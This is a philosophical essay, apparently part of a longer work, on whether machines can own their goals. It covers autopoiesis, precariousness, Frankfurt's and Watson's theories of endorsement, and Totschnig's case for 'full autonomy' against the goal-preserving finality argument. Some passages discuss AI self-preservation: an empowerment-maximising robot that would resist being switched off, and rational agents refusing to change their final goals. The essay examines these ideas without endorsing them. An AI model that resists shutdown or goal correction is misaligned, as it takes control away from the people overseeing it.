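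In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) ask who would judge whether a supposed AI agent's actions succeed, the agent or its creator. When the factory robot leaves a wheel loose, the standard it fails to meet is the factory's. They conclude that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it.

### Goals that belong to a body

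Haselager's 2005 argument can be used to accept this objection for achievement and reject it for hunger. Haselager argues that a system can have its own goals without having chosen them, provided that they matter to its success or failure. A robot's goals are its own when they arise from its body and control system continually working to maintain homeostasis, a stable internal condition. A robot that regulates its energy is therefore pursuing its own goal, even though it is not free to ignore it. By this standard, the factory robot owns its goals of charging and cooling down, but not its goal of attaching tyres.

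Haselager thought robots would gain autonomy if engineers did less of the designing. In evolutionary robotics, a program tests many variants of a robot's control system, keeps the most successful and varies them again, so no engineer writes the resulting behaviour. Evolving the body together with the control system would tie the robot's goals more closely to its body.

The condition is easy to meet, however. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low also regulates its energy, but few people would say it has a goal of its own. When the battery is flat, the phone stays much as it is until somebody charges it. If ownership depends on the body, the body probably has to do more than keep one quantity within limits.

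### How a living cell produces itself

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal*, distinguish behavioural from constitutive autonomy. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does, such as coping flexibly with its surroundings. They class most goal-based definitions as behavioural, because these let a designer decide what the system is and where it begins and ends. A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains its own identity. This idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as "autopoietic", or self-producing.

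A living cell is the standard example. The biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, describes a cycle of processes that make one another possible:

1. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, including proteins and the fats that form its membrane.
2. The proteins fold into working shapes and the membrane assembles. Both require particular chemical conditions inside the cell.
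3. To maintain those conditions, the cell moves nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane.
4. This transport requires an intact membrane and working transport proteins, which the cell makes in the first two steps.

The environment supplies raw materials and energy, but the cell makes its own parts. If transport stops, the conditions inside the cell change, new proteins no longer fold correctly, and metabolism runs short of enzymes. The membrane then deteriorates because nothing repairs it.

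A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Jaeger excludes flames because they do not build anything that directs their later activity. A cell, by contrast, uses energy to make enzymes, which direct its chemical reactions, and some of those reactions produce more enzymes.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, generalise from the cell to define an autonomous system as one composed of several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Conditions are precarious if the processes would run down when isolated from one another, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. A liver, for example, soon decays outside a body, unlike a robot's gearbox, which will keep for years on a shelf.

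Precariousness gives the cell something at stake. The cell exists only while its processes continue, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody else wants. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, it benefits itself. The factory robot can spend a month unplugged in a storeroom and then carry on as before, so a flat battery is bad for it only in the sense that somebody wants it to work.

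Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that if a designer fully specifies a system's identity and the system cannot regenerate itself, it can only follow the laws in its design. Its goals remain its designer's, however flexibly it behaves. This view is stricter than Haselager's because the factory robot's hunger, like its achievement motivation, does not count as the robot's own. Hunger maintains a charge level that the designer chose, and charging does not rebuild any of the robot's parts.

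Froese and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter view has a drawback, because constitutive autonomy is mostly restricted to organisms, while nearly every robot and organism has behavioural autonomy in some sense. They propose treating the two as separate dimensions. Varela thought that a system either produces itself or does not, which makes constitutive autonomy absolute, as autonomy is in Luck and d'Inverno's account. Others allow degrees, arguing that systems can contribute more or less to their own persistence.

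### Recent arguments about computers

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI. Jaeger argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, because people supply its instructions, objectives, data and computing environment. The builders of a large language model set its task, even if that task is as general as finding patterns in text in order to continue it. Jaeger thinks learning from huge datasets only makes the builders' role harder to see.

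Jaeger grants that a program can simulate self-production. Researchers have done so with cellular automata, which are grids whose units change according to simple rules, and with programs whose operations can rewrite their own rules. But engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, and a simulated cell does nothing to build or repair the chip that runs it. In a living cell, by contrast, genes specify the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

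Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to motivation. They accept that a designer can give a machine something that mimics motivation, but hold that "true internal motivation can only arise from precariousness". In their view, a system that cannot perish, or at least suffer strain or damage, has no reason to act, which is why an algorithm does nothing until somebody runs it.

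In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) compare current AI systems with people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Developers impose values on the systems through training, data and feedback, and the systems cannot critically revise those values. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out genuine agency in future systems.

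*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, November 2026) added an argument about computation itself, mainly to criticise computational theories of consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto argue that what a system computes depends partly on how an observer divides up its states and draws its boundaries, not on the physical facts alone. If so, describing the factory robot as computing that its battery is low does not make a low battery matter to the robot. They also allow that artificial minds are possible if the physical organisation is right.

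These writers object that somebody else supplied the machine's goals and that nothing is at stake for the machine, but either objection could hold without the other. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Anything created there would have a maker, so Jaeger cannot think that having a maker rules out having goals of one's own. Varela believed that people could in principle build self-producing systems, and Di Paolo and Iizuka see no contradiction in designing the conditions under which a system forms itself. In their view, today's machines fall short because they don't produce themselves, and a designer is an obstacle only by fixing what the machine is.

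The claim that nothing matters to a system that cannot perish is too strong if it concerns survival alone. A woman who discovered that she was immortal and invulnerable would still have reasons to listen to music. People also risk their lives for causes and for strangers. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice among organisms by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species, but this explains the behavior of bees better than that of people who risk their lives climbing mountains.

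A better answer, from Di Paolo and Iizuka, is that metabolism makes other values possible without determining what they are. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) considers whether habits might be identities of a higher kind, beyond the organism. A pianist's technique, for example, fades without practice, and practising restores it, so the pianist can lose something without dying. But if a habit can provide enough of a stake, a robot might acquire such a habit without having a metabolism. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept something close to this, since they think artificial autonomy may not require a fully self-producing machine.

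### The comparison with evolution

Nobody chooses to feel hunger, fear or sexual desire. These drives came from evolution, and people still regard them as their own. If a motivation cannot belong to an agent because it came from outside, then the objection to the factory robot applies to humans too.

Critics can answer that the robot's achievement serves a purpose of the factory's owner, whereas natural selection has no purpose for human hunger to serve. This difference is real, but whether a motivation is the agent's own probably doesn't depend on it. Breeders gave sheepdogs an urge to herd because shepherds wanted their sheep moved, yet a young sheepdog that rounds up ducks in a park is still following its own urge.

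Another answer is that genes don't determine most of an organism's decisions. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives the example of a hare escaping from a predator. Its genes may make it generally averse to risk, but they don't determine whether it darts left or right, hides or fights. The hare decides that based on its circumstances and what it has learned. But the factory robot's designer doesn't decide whether it will fit a tyre or recharge at three o'clock either. That depends on the battery, the temperature of the machinery and the goals the robot already has. The hare has far more to draw on, but this is a difference of degree.

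The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) make the best case that origins matter in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They argue that a robot's history could prevent it from being autonomous or morally responsible, even if engineers could give it consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values.

Defenders of this view rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth and secretly hires brainwashers, who erase her competing values and replace them with Ann's. Beth now loves working all day, and on reflection she approves of her new life as fully as Ann does of hers. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now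 alike in every relevant respect. If that is right, autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to have its values.

Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that genes and upbringing shape people too, but reply that the kind of outside influence matters. On Mele's account, a value is not authentically a person's own if the person cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. This can apply to values an agent has had from the start, such as those a devil might build into a creature when making it. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in the same position. Even a robot that learns needs some built-in objective, such as a reward to maximise, to motivate it to learn, and it apparently cannot get rid of that objective.

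But the same condition seems to rule out human hunger as a person's own motivation. People cannot stop wanting food or minding pain, and they did not arrange to be this way. Evolution is not a person, but this makes no difference, because Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. So either our most basic drives are not our own, or a drive can be ours even if we cannot shed it.

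Beth's case also differs from the robot's because the brainwashers destroyed values that she had spent years working out, while a new robot has no earlier values to destroy. Much of the wrong done to Beth lies in that destruction. Mele's example of the devil is meant to show that this difference doesn't matter, but it is much less persuasive than Beth's case because the devil's creature, like every newborn animal, starts life with drives that it did not choose.

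The biological side of the comparison is also disputed. Some biologists and philosophers claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. *Biological agency*, a paper written for evolutionary biologists, rejects this claim as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. This removes one reason for thinking that machines could never produce themselves, but it does not refute the idea of constitutive autonomy, because a cell can produce itself by ordinary mechanisms.

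### Having a cause and serving a further goal

Luck and d'Inverno also have their own reply, based on the word "non-derivative". A non-derivative motivation serves no further goal, but it can still have a cause, as human hunger does. The owner's wish for finished cars explains why the robot has its achievement motivation, but the robot does not fit tyres to please the owner or make a profit, because it has neither goal.

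If the factory went bankrupt and everyone forgot to switch the robot off, it would keep fitting tyres for as long as it had power, tyres and cars. Installing a motivation is therefore not quite the same as delegating at a higher level. Someone who delegates a goal can withdraw it by cancelling the request, but the owner would have to alter the robot to remove its motivation.

This reply shows that the robot does not hold its motivation on the owner's behalf, but not that the motivation belongs to the robot in any richer sense. A music box also keeps playing after its owner leaves the room, but that does not make the tune matter to the box.

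### Giving a machine something to lose

If machines lack goals of their own because they have nothing at stake, engineers could try to give them a stake. A crude method would be to fit the factory robot with a device that burns out its circuits unless it attaches ten tyres an hour. But this would be more like threatening the robot than making it autonomous. If the robot had any goal of its own, it would be to survive, and attaching tyres would only be a means to that. The device also would not make the robot self-producing, since attaching tyres would not repair or replace any of its parts.

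A more serious attempt would start with the materials. Froese and colleagues describe work since the early 1990s on chemical models of cells that chemists could build in a laboratory. Others have simulated self-production on computers since 1974, although researchers disagree about whether a simulation can be an instance of it. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026), which belongs to this computational tradition, acknowledges that most traditional computational processes do not qualify as self-producing, because external factors define their function.

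Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a drive that does not depend on any particular task. Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will perceive next. An agent that maximises it keeps its options open. The definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S′).

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its action and S′ is what its sensors register next. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one could learn about the action from the sensor readings. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the available actions.

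Suppose a robot on an open floor can move one step north, south, east or west and can sense exactly where it ends up. Its four actions have four distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the moves leave it where it is, so only two results are possible and its empowerment is 1 bit. If its battery is flat, its actions have no effect and its empowerment is 0. Its empowerment would also be 0 if it could move but had no working sensors.

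A robot with this drive would tend to avoid dead ends and flat batteries, even though nobody had given it those goals. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents that maximised empowerment kept themselves running even when energy was scarce. Guckelsberger and Salge also point out that such a robot would try to stop people from switching it off, since being off reduces its empowerment to zero. A robot designed only to keep its battery charged would have no reason to resist, because its battery can be full while it is off.

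Empowerment answers part of the installed-purpose objection because it concerns the robot's own ability to act and perceive, whereas achievement concerns tyres, which the owner wants. But somebody still has to build the drive into the robot, so anyone who objects to designed motivations as such will also object to empowerment.

The drive also does not give the agent a stake in its own existence. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that empowerment can help to maintain a precarious existence but cannot create one, and that switching off most current robots does little harm because those robots do not need continuous repair. They treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, in which the agent cannot recover by itself, but the match is imperfect. A patient under deep anaesthesia can neither act nor perceive, yet wakes up when the drug wears off because the body has kept maintaining itself. Their argument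 also assumes that a boundary between the agent and its world already exists. A cell makes its own boundary, but an engineer can calculate empowerment for any boundary.

### Whether origin or present role decides ownership

The disagreement is about whether a motivation belongs to an agent because of where it came from or because of what it does in the agent now. Ordinary examples do not separate these possibilities well, because wild animals produce themselves and have no designer, while robots have a designer and do not produce themselves. Two unusual cases separate them better. One is a bacterium that engineers build from scratch to digest spilled oil, but that feeds, repairs itself and can die. The other is an exact copy of the factory robot that forms by chance in a scrapyard.

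| Case | If a designer's purpose rules out ownership | If ownership requires self-production | If having motivations is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild bacterium | Can have its own goals | Has its own goals | Depends on whether it has motivations |
| Engineered bacterium | Has none of its own | Has its own goals | Depends on whether it has motivations |
| Factory robot | Has none of its own | Has none of its own | Has its own goals |
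| Chance copy of the robot | Can have its own goals | Has none of its own | Has its own goals |

The chance copy is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a designer's purpose determines whether an agent's goals are its own. It has the same parts as the factory robot and would respond in the same way to any test, yet on this view only the factory robot would lack goals of its own. The engineered bacterium is also a difficult case, since starving harms it as much as it harms a wild one. Similarly, a violinist who learned that her parents had selected her as an embryo for genes that favour a love of music would have no reason to conclude that the love was really her parents'.

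The origin of a motivation can still matter to responsibility, which is Hakli and Mäkelä's main concern. If a designer built greed into a robot and the robot robbed a bank, the police would be right to investigate the designer. But the greed could be the robot's own, in the sense that the robot did not rob the bank for anyone else's sake.

A motivation's present role therefore seems the better basis for ownership, but this leaves open which role counts. Luck and d'Inverno require a motivation to generate goals without serving a further goal, while Varela, Di Paolo and Jaeger require it to be connected to a life that the agent can lose. The factory robot's achievement motivation meets the first condition but not the second. Choosing between these conditions is partly a choice about what "own" should mean, since a purpose can belong to no one else and still not matter to the agent that has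 it.

Experiments cannot settle that choice, but they could show which systems have something at stake. *A Matter of Time* (2026) asks when a system's organisation is internally regenerated, precarious and tied to the system's continued existence. An engineer could damage a part to see whether the system rebuilds it, or stop one process to see whether the others run down. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to distinguish a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it. They look for a loop that the system generates by "internal coarse-graining" (roughly, forming a simplified version of its own detailed activity). A reliable test of this kind would partly answer Bishop and Nasuto's worry that the boundaries exist only for the observer.

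The most informative result would be a designed machine that passed such tests and whose motivations helped keep it in existence. Anyone who still denied that those motivations were its own could point only to the machine's origin, and would have to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to the sheepdog.

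## The view that autonomy requires the power to revise one's ends

A robot could have its own motivations and still have no control over what they are. Some philosophers think an agent is autonomous only if it can endorse or reject its motivations. Others think it must also be able to replace its deepest ends.

Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "higher-order", but they mean only that motivations stand above goals and produce them. In philosophy, a higher-order desire is usually a desire about another desire. For example, a man on a diet may want cake and also want to stop wanting it. The factory robot's hunger is not higher-order in this sense, because it concerns electricity and not the robot's other motives. Sloman's motive comparators come closer, since they act on other motives, but a comparator can settle which motive takes priority without the agent caring about the result.

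### Frankfurt's wanton

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that what makes someone a person is having "second-order volitions", which are desires that a certain desire be the one that leads to action. Wanting to have a desire is not enough. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to act on it. Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons.

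Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants the desire to abstain to win. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, to take the drug and to refrain, but does not care which prevails. According to Frankfurt, none of the three has free will, because the craving would win whatever they wanted. But the willing addict takes the drug freely, because they have made the craving their own by endorsing it.

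A wanton has no preference about which of its desires it acts on. It may still plan carefully, put off a small pleasure for a larger one and find ingenious ways to get what it wants.

An autonomous agent in SMART can be a wanton. Luck and d'Inverno would call the factory robot autonomous, for example, though nothing in their definitions requires it to care whether achievement or hunger prevails. A designer could add such a preference, perhaps by treating the strengths of the robot's motivations as attributes and putting "achievement is stronger than hunger" in its goal base. The robot might then resemble the unwilling addict whenever hunger won.

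This does not show that the robot's goals belong to somebody else. Frankfurt accepts that both of the unwilling addict's conflicting desires are literally the addict's own. A wanton's desires are also its own, but the wanton has no view about them. In the Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) traced the capacity for such views to people's ability to observe their own mental life as if from a distance, and to approve or disapprove of what they notice.

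Frankfurt's essay was about free will and personhood, but philosophers have also used it to explain autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a family of theories in which agents govern themselves when their motives agree with their own point of view. In Frankfurt's version, an agent's highest-order desires make up that point of view.

### Watson's objection

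Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked whether someone could also be a wanton about second-order desires. Suppose the unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to prevail, but also wants to be a carefree person who gives in to cravings. If the addict does not care which of these second-order desires prevails, the original problem recurs one level up. The addict might have a third-order desire for one of them to prevail, but could be indifferent to that desire as well. For Watson, a higher-order desire is just another competing desire, and its order gives it no special authority.

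This regress is harder to stop than the regress of adopted goals, which could end at any source that no other agent had supplied. Frankfurt cannot end the hierarchy of desires at just any desire, because its purpose was to identify which desires the agent endorses.

Frankfurt anticipated the difficulty in his essay, using the example of a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to act on his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to have that second-order desire, he can answer that the question does not arise. The man's decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so he does not need to form a new desire at each one.

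The reply describes ordinary life well. A woman who has given up smoking without doubts does not need a further desire to confirm her decision. But Watson answers that if being decisive only means refusing to consider higher-order desires, the stopping place is arbitrary. If commitment means more than that, then the commitment itself makes a desire the person's own, and the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as giving up smoking, without first considering their desires about their desires.

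Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. This stops the regress, since an absence does not need a further desire to support it. However, a robot with one built-in second-order preference and no ability to question it would never feel restless, so satisfaction alone does not distinguish it from an agent that has questioned its preference and settled on it.

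Watson instead distinguishes valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face, yet see nothing good in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles they would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as making up a good and defensible life. Free agents can act on their values, whereas a kleptomaniac steals regardless of them.

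Watson's view also allows people to reject some of their values, but only from the standpoint of others they keep. A lawyer might give up ambition because she values her children more, but she could not step outside all her values at once and still have grounds for choosing anything. The hierarchy therefore needs no highest level, because an agent can judge any one value by the rest. Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defended Watson's theory against Sarah Buss's argument that theories of this kind also face a vicious regress.

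Neither theory deals well with agents whose outlook someone else has deliberately shaped. In the introduction to the 1982 collection *Free Will*, Watson notes that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might act on their second-order volitions. He admits in a footnote that the same problem affects *Free Agency*. A person in full harmony with conditioned values would count as free under both accounts.

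One response is to require that agents be able to change their values when they find good reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories based on an agent's reasoning often include this ability. By contrast, strict defenders of harmony think people can act autonomously on desires so central to their identity that they could not even want to resist them. Wheeler argues that a fully autonomous agent must be able to take on new values and desires in light of experience and evidence. This requires more than reflective modification in Boden's sense, which could be limited to an agent's methods.

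### Full autonomy and the self-given law

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, applies the strongest version of this demand to machines. It comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that an autonomous will gives itself the law. Totschnig takes this to mean choosing one's own goal or principle of action, and calls it "full autonomy". An agent that decided to devote itself to knowledge or justice would have full autonomy, but one with a predetermined, unchangeable goal would not. Kant's own idea was narrower, since he thought the law a rational being gives itself is the moral law, which is the same for everyone, whereas Totschnig's agent might give itself almost any project.

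Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous AI is possible in principle, without claiming that anyone could build one in 2020. The main obstacle is an argument common among writers on advanced AI, including the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Totschnig calls it the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its present final goal.
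2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. So a rational agent will not change its final goal.

Suppose an AI's final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make a million paper clips. If it adopts the goal of planting trees instead, it expects to make a thousand paper clips and plant a million trees. The trees count for nothing by its present goal, so keeping the goal is a thousand times better. If U is the agent's present utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy its goal, then the agent will switch only if

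U(switch) > U(keep).

The result depends on the agent judging both futures by its present goal. If it judged each future by the goal it would have in that future, both would score a million, and it might switch to any goal easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modification and judges them by its current utility function.

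One objection to the finality argument is that people do change their ultimate aims. A campaigner may give up a political cause to live for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution and society have left people with competing impulses, so the campaigner never had a single final goal to change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence. Häggström considers an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin one of the best human approximations to a machine's single-mindedness.

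They also warn against assuming that an intelligent machine would find human concerns compelling. Filling the universe with paper clips seems mad to people, but an AI whose only standard for judging goals is the number of paper clips would have no reason to agree. This is the strongest form of the argument because it applies even to an AI intelligent enough to think about its goal. Thinking about the goal would still give the AI no reason to reject it.

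### What the finality argument establishes

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an AI whose final goal was making paper clips could not take a broader view, see that preserving ecosystems was worthier, and switch to that goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have had paper clips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make them until it found something worthier.

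This answer saves the finality argument but makes it much less useful. If every change of final goal proves that the old goal was not final, then no agent could be a counterexample, and the argument cannot be used to predict which agents will keep their apparent goals. To find out whether a particular AI will go on making paper clips, we would still have to examine how it works.

Even committed defenders allow some exceptions. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paper-clip maker and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy it and every paper clip it can find if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if it obeys. The paper-clip maker obeys, because that leads to more paper clips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a gentler case, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always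 honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it.

The prisoner changes its final goal but does not give itself a law, because its old goal supplies the reason for the change and the captor chooses the new goal. The ability to change a final goal is therefore not enough for full autonomy. The agent must also make the change because of its own judgement about which ends are worth having.

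In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) later disputed the word "rational". They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a necessary means to a goal it currently has, because it has not yet neglected the goal before the change and no longer has it afterwards. Similarly, someone who intends to run a marathon but refuses to train can resolve the inconsistency either by training or by giving up the marathon.

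Even if changing a final goal need not be irrational, an AI could still be very unlikely to do it. A machine that chooses whichever action it expects to produce the most paper clips will not choose to give up that goal. The finality argument therefore works better as a prediction about machines of that design than as a claim about all rational agents.

### Whether learning changes what a goal means

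Totschnig's own objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's final goal as separate from its understanding of the world. According to Totschnig, that understanding affects both what the goal means to the agent and whether the agent considers it valid.

The argument about meaning begins with a puzzle from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose the AI has used up all the world's paper and all the people who might clip it. It must decide whether the bent wires it is producing are still paper clips, although nobody can ever use them to clip paper. If it decides they are not, it has no reason to turn everything into bent wire.

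Petersen suggested that designers might avoid the puzzle by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. The definition of the metre, for example, relies on the concepts of light, vacuum and the second. An engineer ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to reject the order as meaningless or work out what whoever gave it would have wanted. Bostrom also acknowledges that a developing AI might discover that its earlier ways of thinking about values rested on confusions.

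Totschnig concludes that reinterpreting a goal amounts, for all practical purposes, to full autonomy, because the agent determines what its goal will be. This goes too far in simple cases. If a dispatcher tells a robot to take a parcel to the mayor, and the robot learns that a new mayor has been elected, it will go to a different house because it has found out what the order requires, not because it has chosen a new end. The phlogiston case gives the agent more freedom, because the facts do not settle what the order now means. An agent that settled such questions by its own standards would have some of the power of judges interpreting an old constitution, who can change the law a great deal but still have to start from the text.

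Some goals may also leave nothing to interpret. A program might maximise the number a counter produces, and keep doing so however much it learned about what the counter was supposed to measure. In the commentary *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis points to this gap between a utility function, which measures some quantity, and a goal in the everyday sense. Dennis finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that pursues paper clips so rigidly, but doubts that this shows one could not exist. The argument about meaning gives designers good reason to expect surprises, but it does not show that a learning agent will choose its own ends.

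### Whether an agent would find its goal valid

Totschnig places more weight on validity. An AI with general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so know that a goal is valid only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals its own values supported. Totschnig considers four theories of where values come from: the objective world, the faculty of reason, an agent's evolution, or its subjective will. Totschnig argues that, on each theory, we should expect the AI to change its original goal once it finds values in the relevant source.

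Totschnig's opponents can reject the premise that every goal needs support from a value. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, like the ends that stop Hume's chains of reasons, so the lack of a further reason does not undermine the goal. The theory that values come from the subjective will creates another problem for Totschnig, because an AI that looked for values in its own will might find only the wish for more paper clips and keep making them.

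Understanding a value is also different from caring about it. An anthropologist can learn exactly what a religion forbids without feeling any inclination to obey. Similarly, an AI might understand why people think killing is wrong and use this knowledge only to predict what they will do.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a point similar to Totschnig's. If a superintelligent Go player can work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, they ask, why can't it also work out that it should reflect on its goals? Häggström replies that the player could consider the idea that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but would reject it as false if "better" meant "leading to more wins". He recognises that this reply assumes values depend on an agent's goals. If there are objective moral truths, the Go player might discover them, but it would still need to care about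 them.

Whether an AI would care that its goals were worthless depends on how judgement connects to motivation. Watson contrasts Hume's view of reason with Plato's, in which judging something to be good is itself a way of wanting it. If an AI worked as Plato thought people do, concluding that paper clips were worthless would weaken its desire to make them. If it worked as Hume thought, the conclusion would have no effect unless the AI already wanted its goals to be worthwhile.

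Whether judgements of worth can motivate an agent is an old dispute about human psychology, but for machines it is at least partly a matter of design, because engineers could build agents that are motivated by such judgements or agents that are not. Totschnig shows that an AI might revise its final goal if its judgements of worth can motivate it. General intelligence alone does not guarantee that they can, so Totschnig is wrong to call the argument from validity incontrovertible.

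Segerdahl (2022), responding to Totschnig on a research ethics blog, worries that both sides are projecting an image onto future AI. One side imagines a more powerful version of today's machines, and the other imagines a mind with human-like general intelligence.

### Dennis on imperfect agents

Dennis agrees with Totschnig that AI systems may change their final goals, but for a different reason. The finality argument assumes that an agent can predict which actions will change its utility function. No agent can predict perfectly, since a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent might therefore change its goal by mistake. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as accepting a good enough option when time is short, and Dennis thinks such a system might sometimes deliberately alter its utility function.

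*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) separates these two kinds of imperfection in a mathematical model. In the model, agents that choose suboptimal actions can drift exponentially from their original goals by modifying themselves, but inaccurate knowledge alone does not cause this drift. This supports Dennis's point about imperfect decision-making more than the point about imperfect predictions.

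Neither kind of imperfection makes an agent fully autonomous. If a robot damaged its own memory and came to want trees instead of paper clips, its goal would have changed without the robot deciding anything or giving itself a law. Dennis has still shown that designers cannot rely on a final goal to stay fixed, which matters for safety.

Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires the ability to change one's final goal. Suppose an AI has the fixed final goal of serving humanity. It makes paper clips until there are enough, and then decides to make something else people need. Dennis expects Totschnig to deny that this AI is fully autonomous, because its final goal never changes. But it would take up and drop projects so flexibly that many people would describe it as fully autonomous. Dennis sees no settled philosophical meaning of "autonomy" by which they would be wrong.

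### Fixed motivations and changing goals

Dennis's example resembles Luck and d'Inverno's theory, in which lasting motivations produce temporary goals. Totschnig discusses a similar design in a footnote. The computer scientists Mark Witkowski and Kostas Stathis required an autonomous agent to set and maintain its own agenda of goals, but their model gave it a preference ordering that determined which goals it would choose. Totschnig objects that what ultimately determines the agent's motivation therefore remains fixed, and that the agent sets only subordinate goals.

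By this standard, the factory robot is not fully autonomous. Its hunger rises and falls, but it cannot decide that fitting tyres is not worthwhile and give up its achievement motivation. Luck and d'Inverno could object that its goals are not subordinate, since they serve no further goal. That is a fair defence of their distinction between motivations and goals, but it does not answer Totschnig's complaint, because the robot still has no control over the motivations that determine its goals.

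The standard is impossible to meet if it requires that nothing in an agent stay fixed while the agent chooses. As Watson points out, people who rejected all their values at once would have no basis for adopting new ones. A more reasonable version requires only that no particular value be beyond revision. People can then revise their ends one at a time, judging each by the values they still hold.

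An agent with several motivations is better able to revise its ends than one with a single final goal. The lawyer could judge her ambition by her love for her children, but the paper-clip AI has nothing to judge its goal by except paper clips. But having several motivations is not enough. If the robot always adds up its motivations by the same formula, the formula works like one fixed ranking, and the robot has no reason to change it. The robot would also need to be able to conclude that one of its motivations was not worth having, and to weaken or remove it as a result.

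The household robot motivated by tidiness and curiosity could provide a test. Suppose it learns that its constant tidying makes the family miserable, judges that tidiness is not a motivation worth having, and removes it. An engineer would have to rule out other explanations before counting this as full autonomy. The robot might have made an error, removed tidiness to leave more time for curiosity, or changed because the family pressed it to. It might also have had an unnoticed wish to please people from the start, in which case Häggström could say that its deepest motivation had never changed.

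To test the last possibility, the engineer should list the robot's motivations in advance and use them to predict what it will do. Copies of the robot could then start with the same motivations and learn different things about the world. According to the finality argument, a copy that foresaw that removing tidiness would make rooms messier and do nothing for its curiosity would keep tidiness, whatever it had learned about the value of a tidy house. If copies with the relevant knowledge gave up tidiness, and the engineer found no hidden motive or fault, that would be good evidence for Totschnig's view.

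## Whether built systems invent goals or only select them

What a robot can want depends on its stock of goals as well as its motivations. In SMART, an autonomous agent takes its goals from a goal base that somebody has to write and that never grows. A critic can therefore object that such an agent only selects goals and does not generate any.

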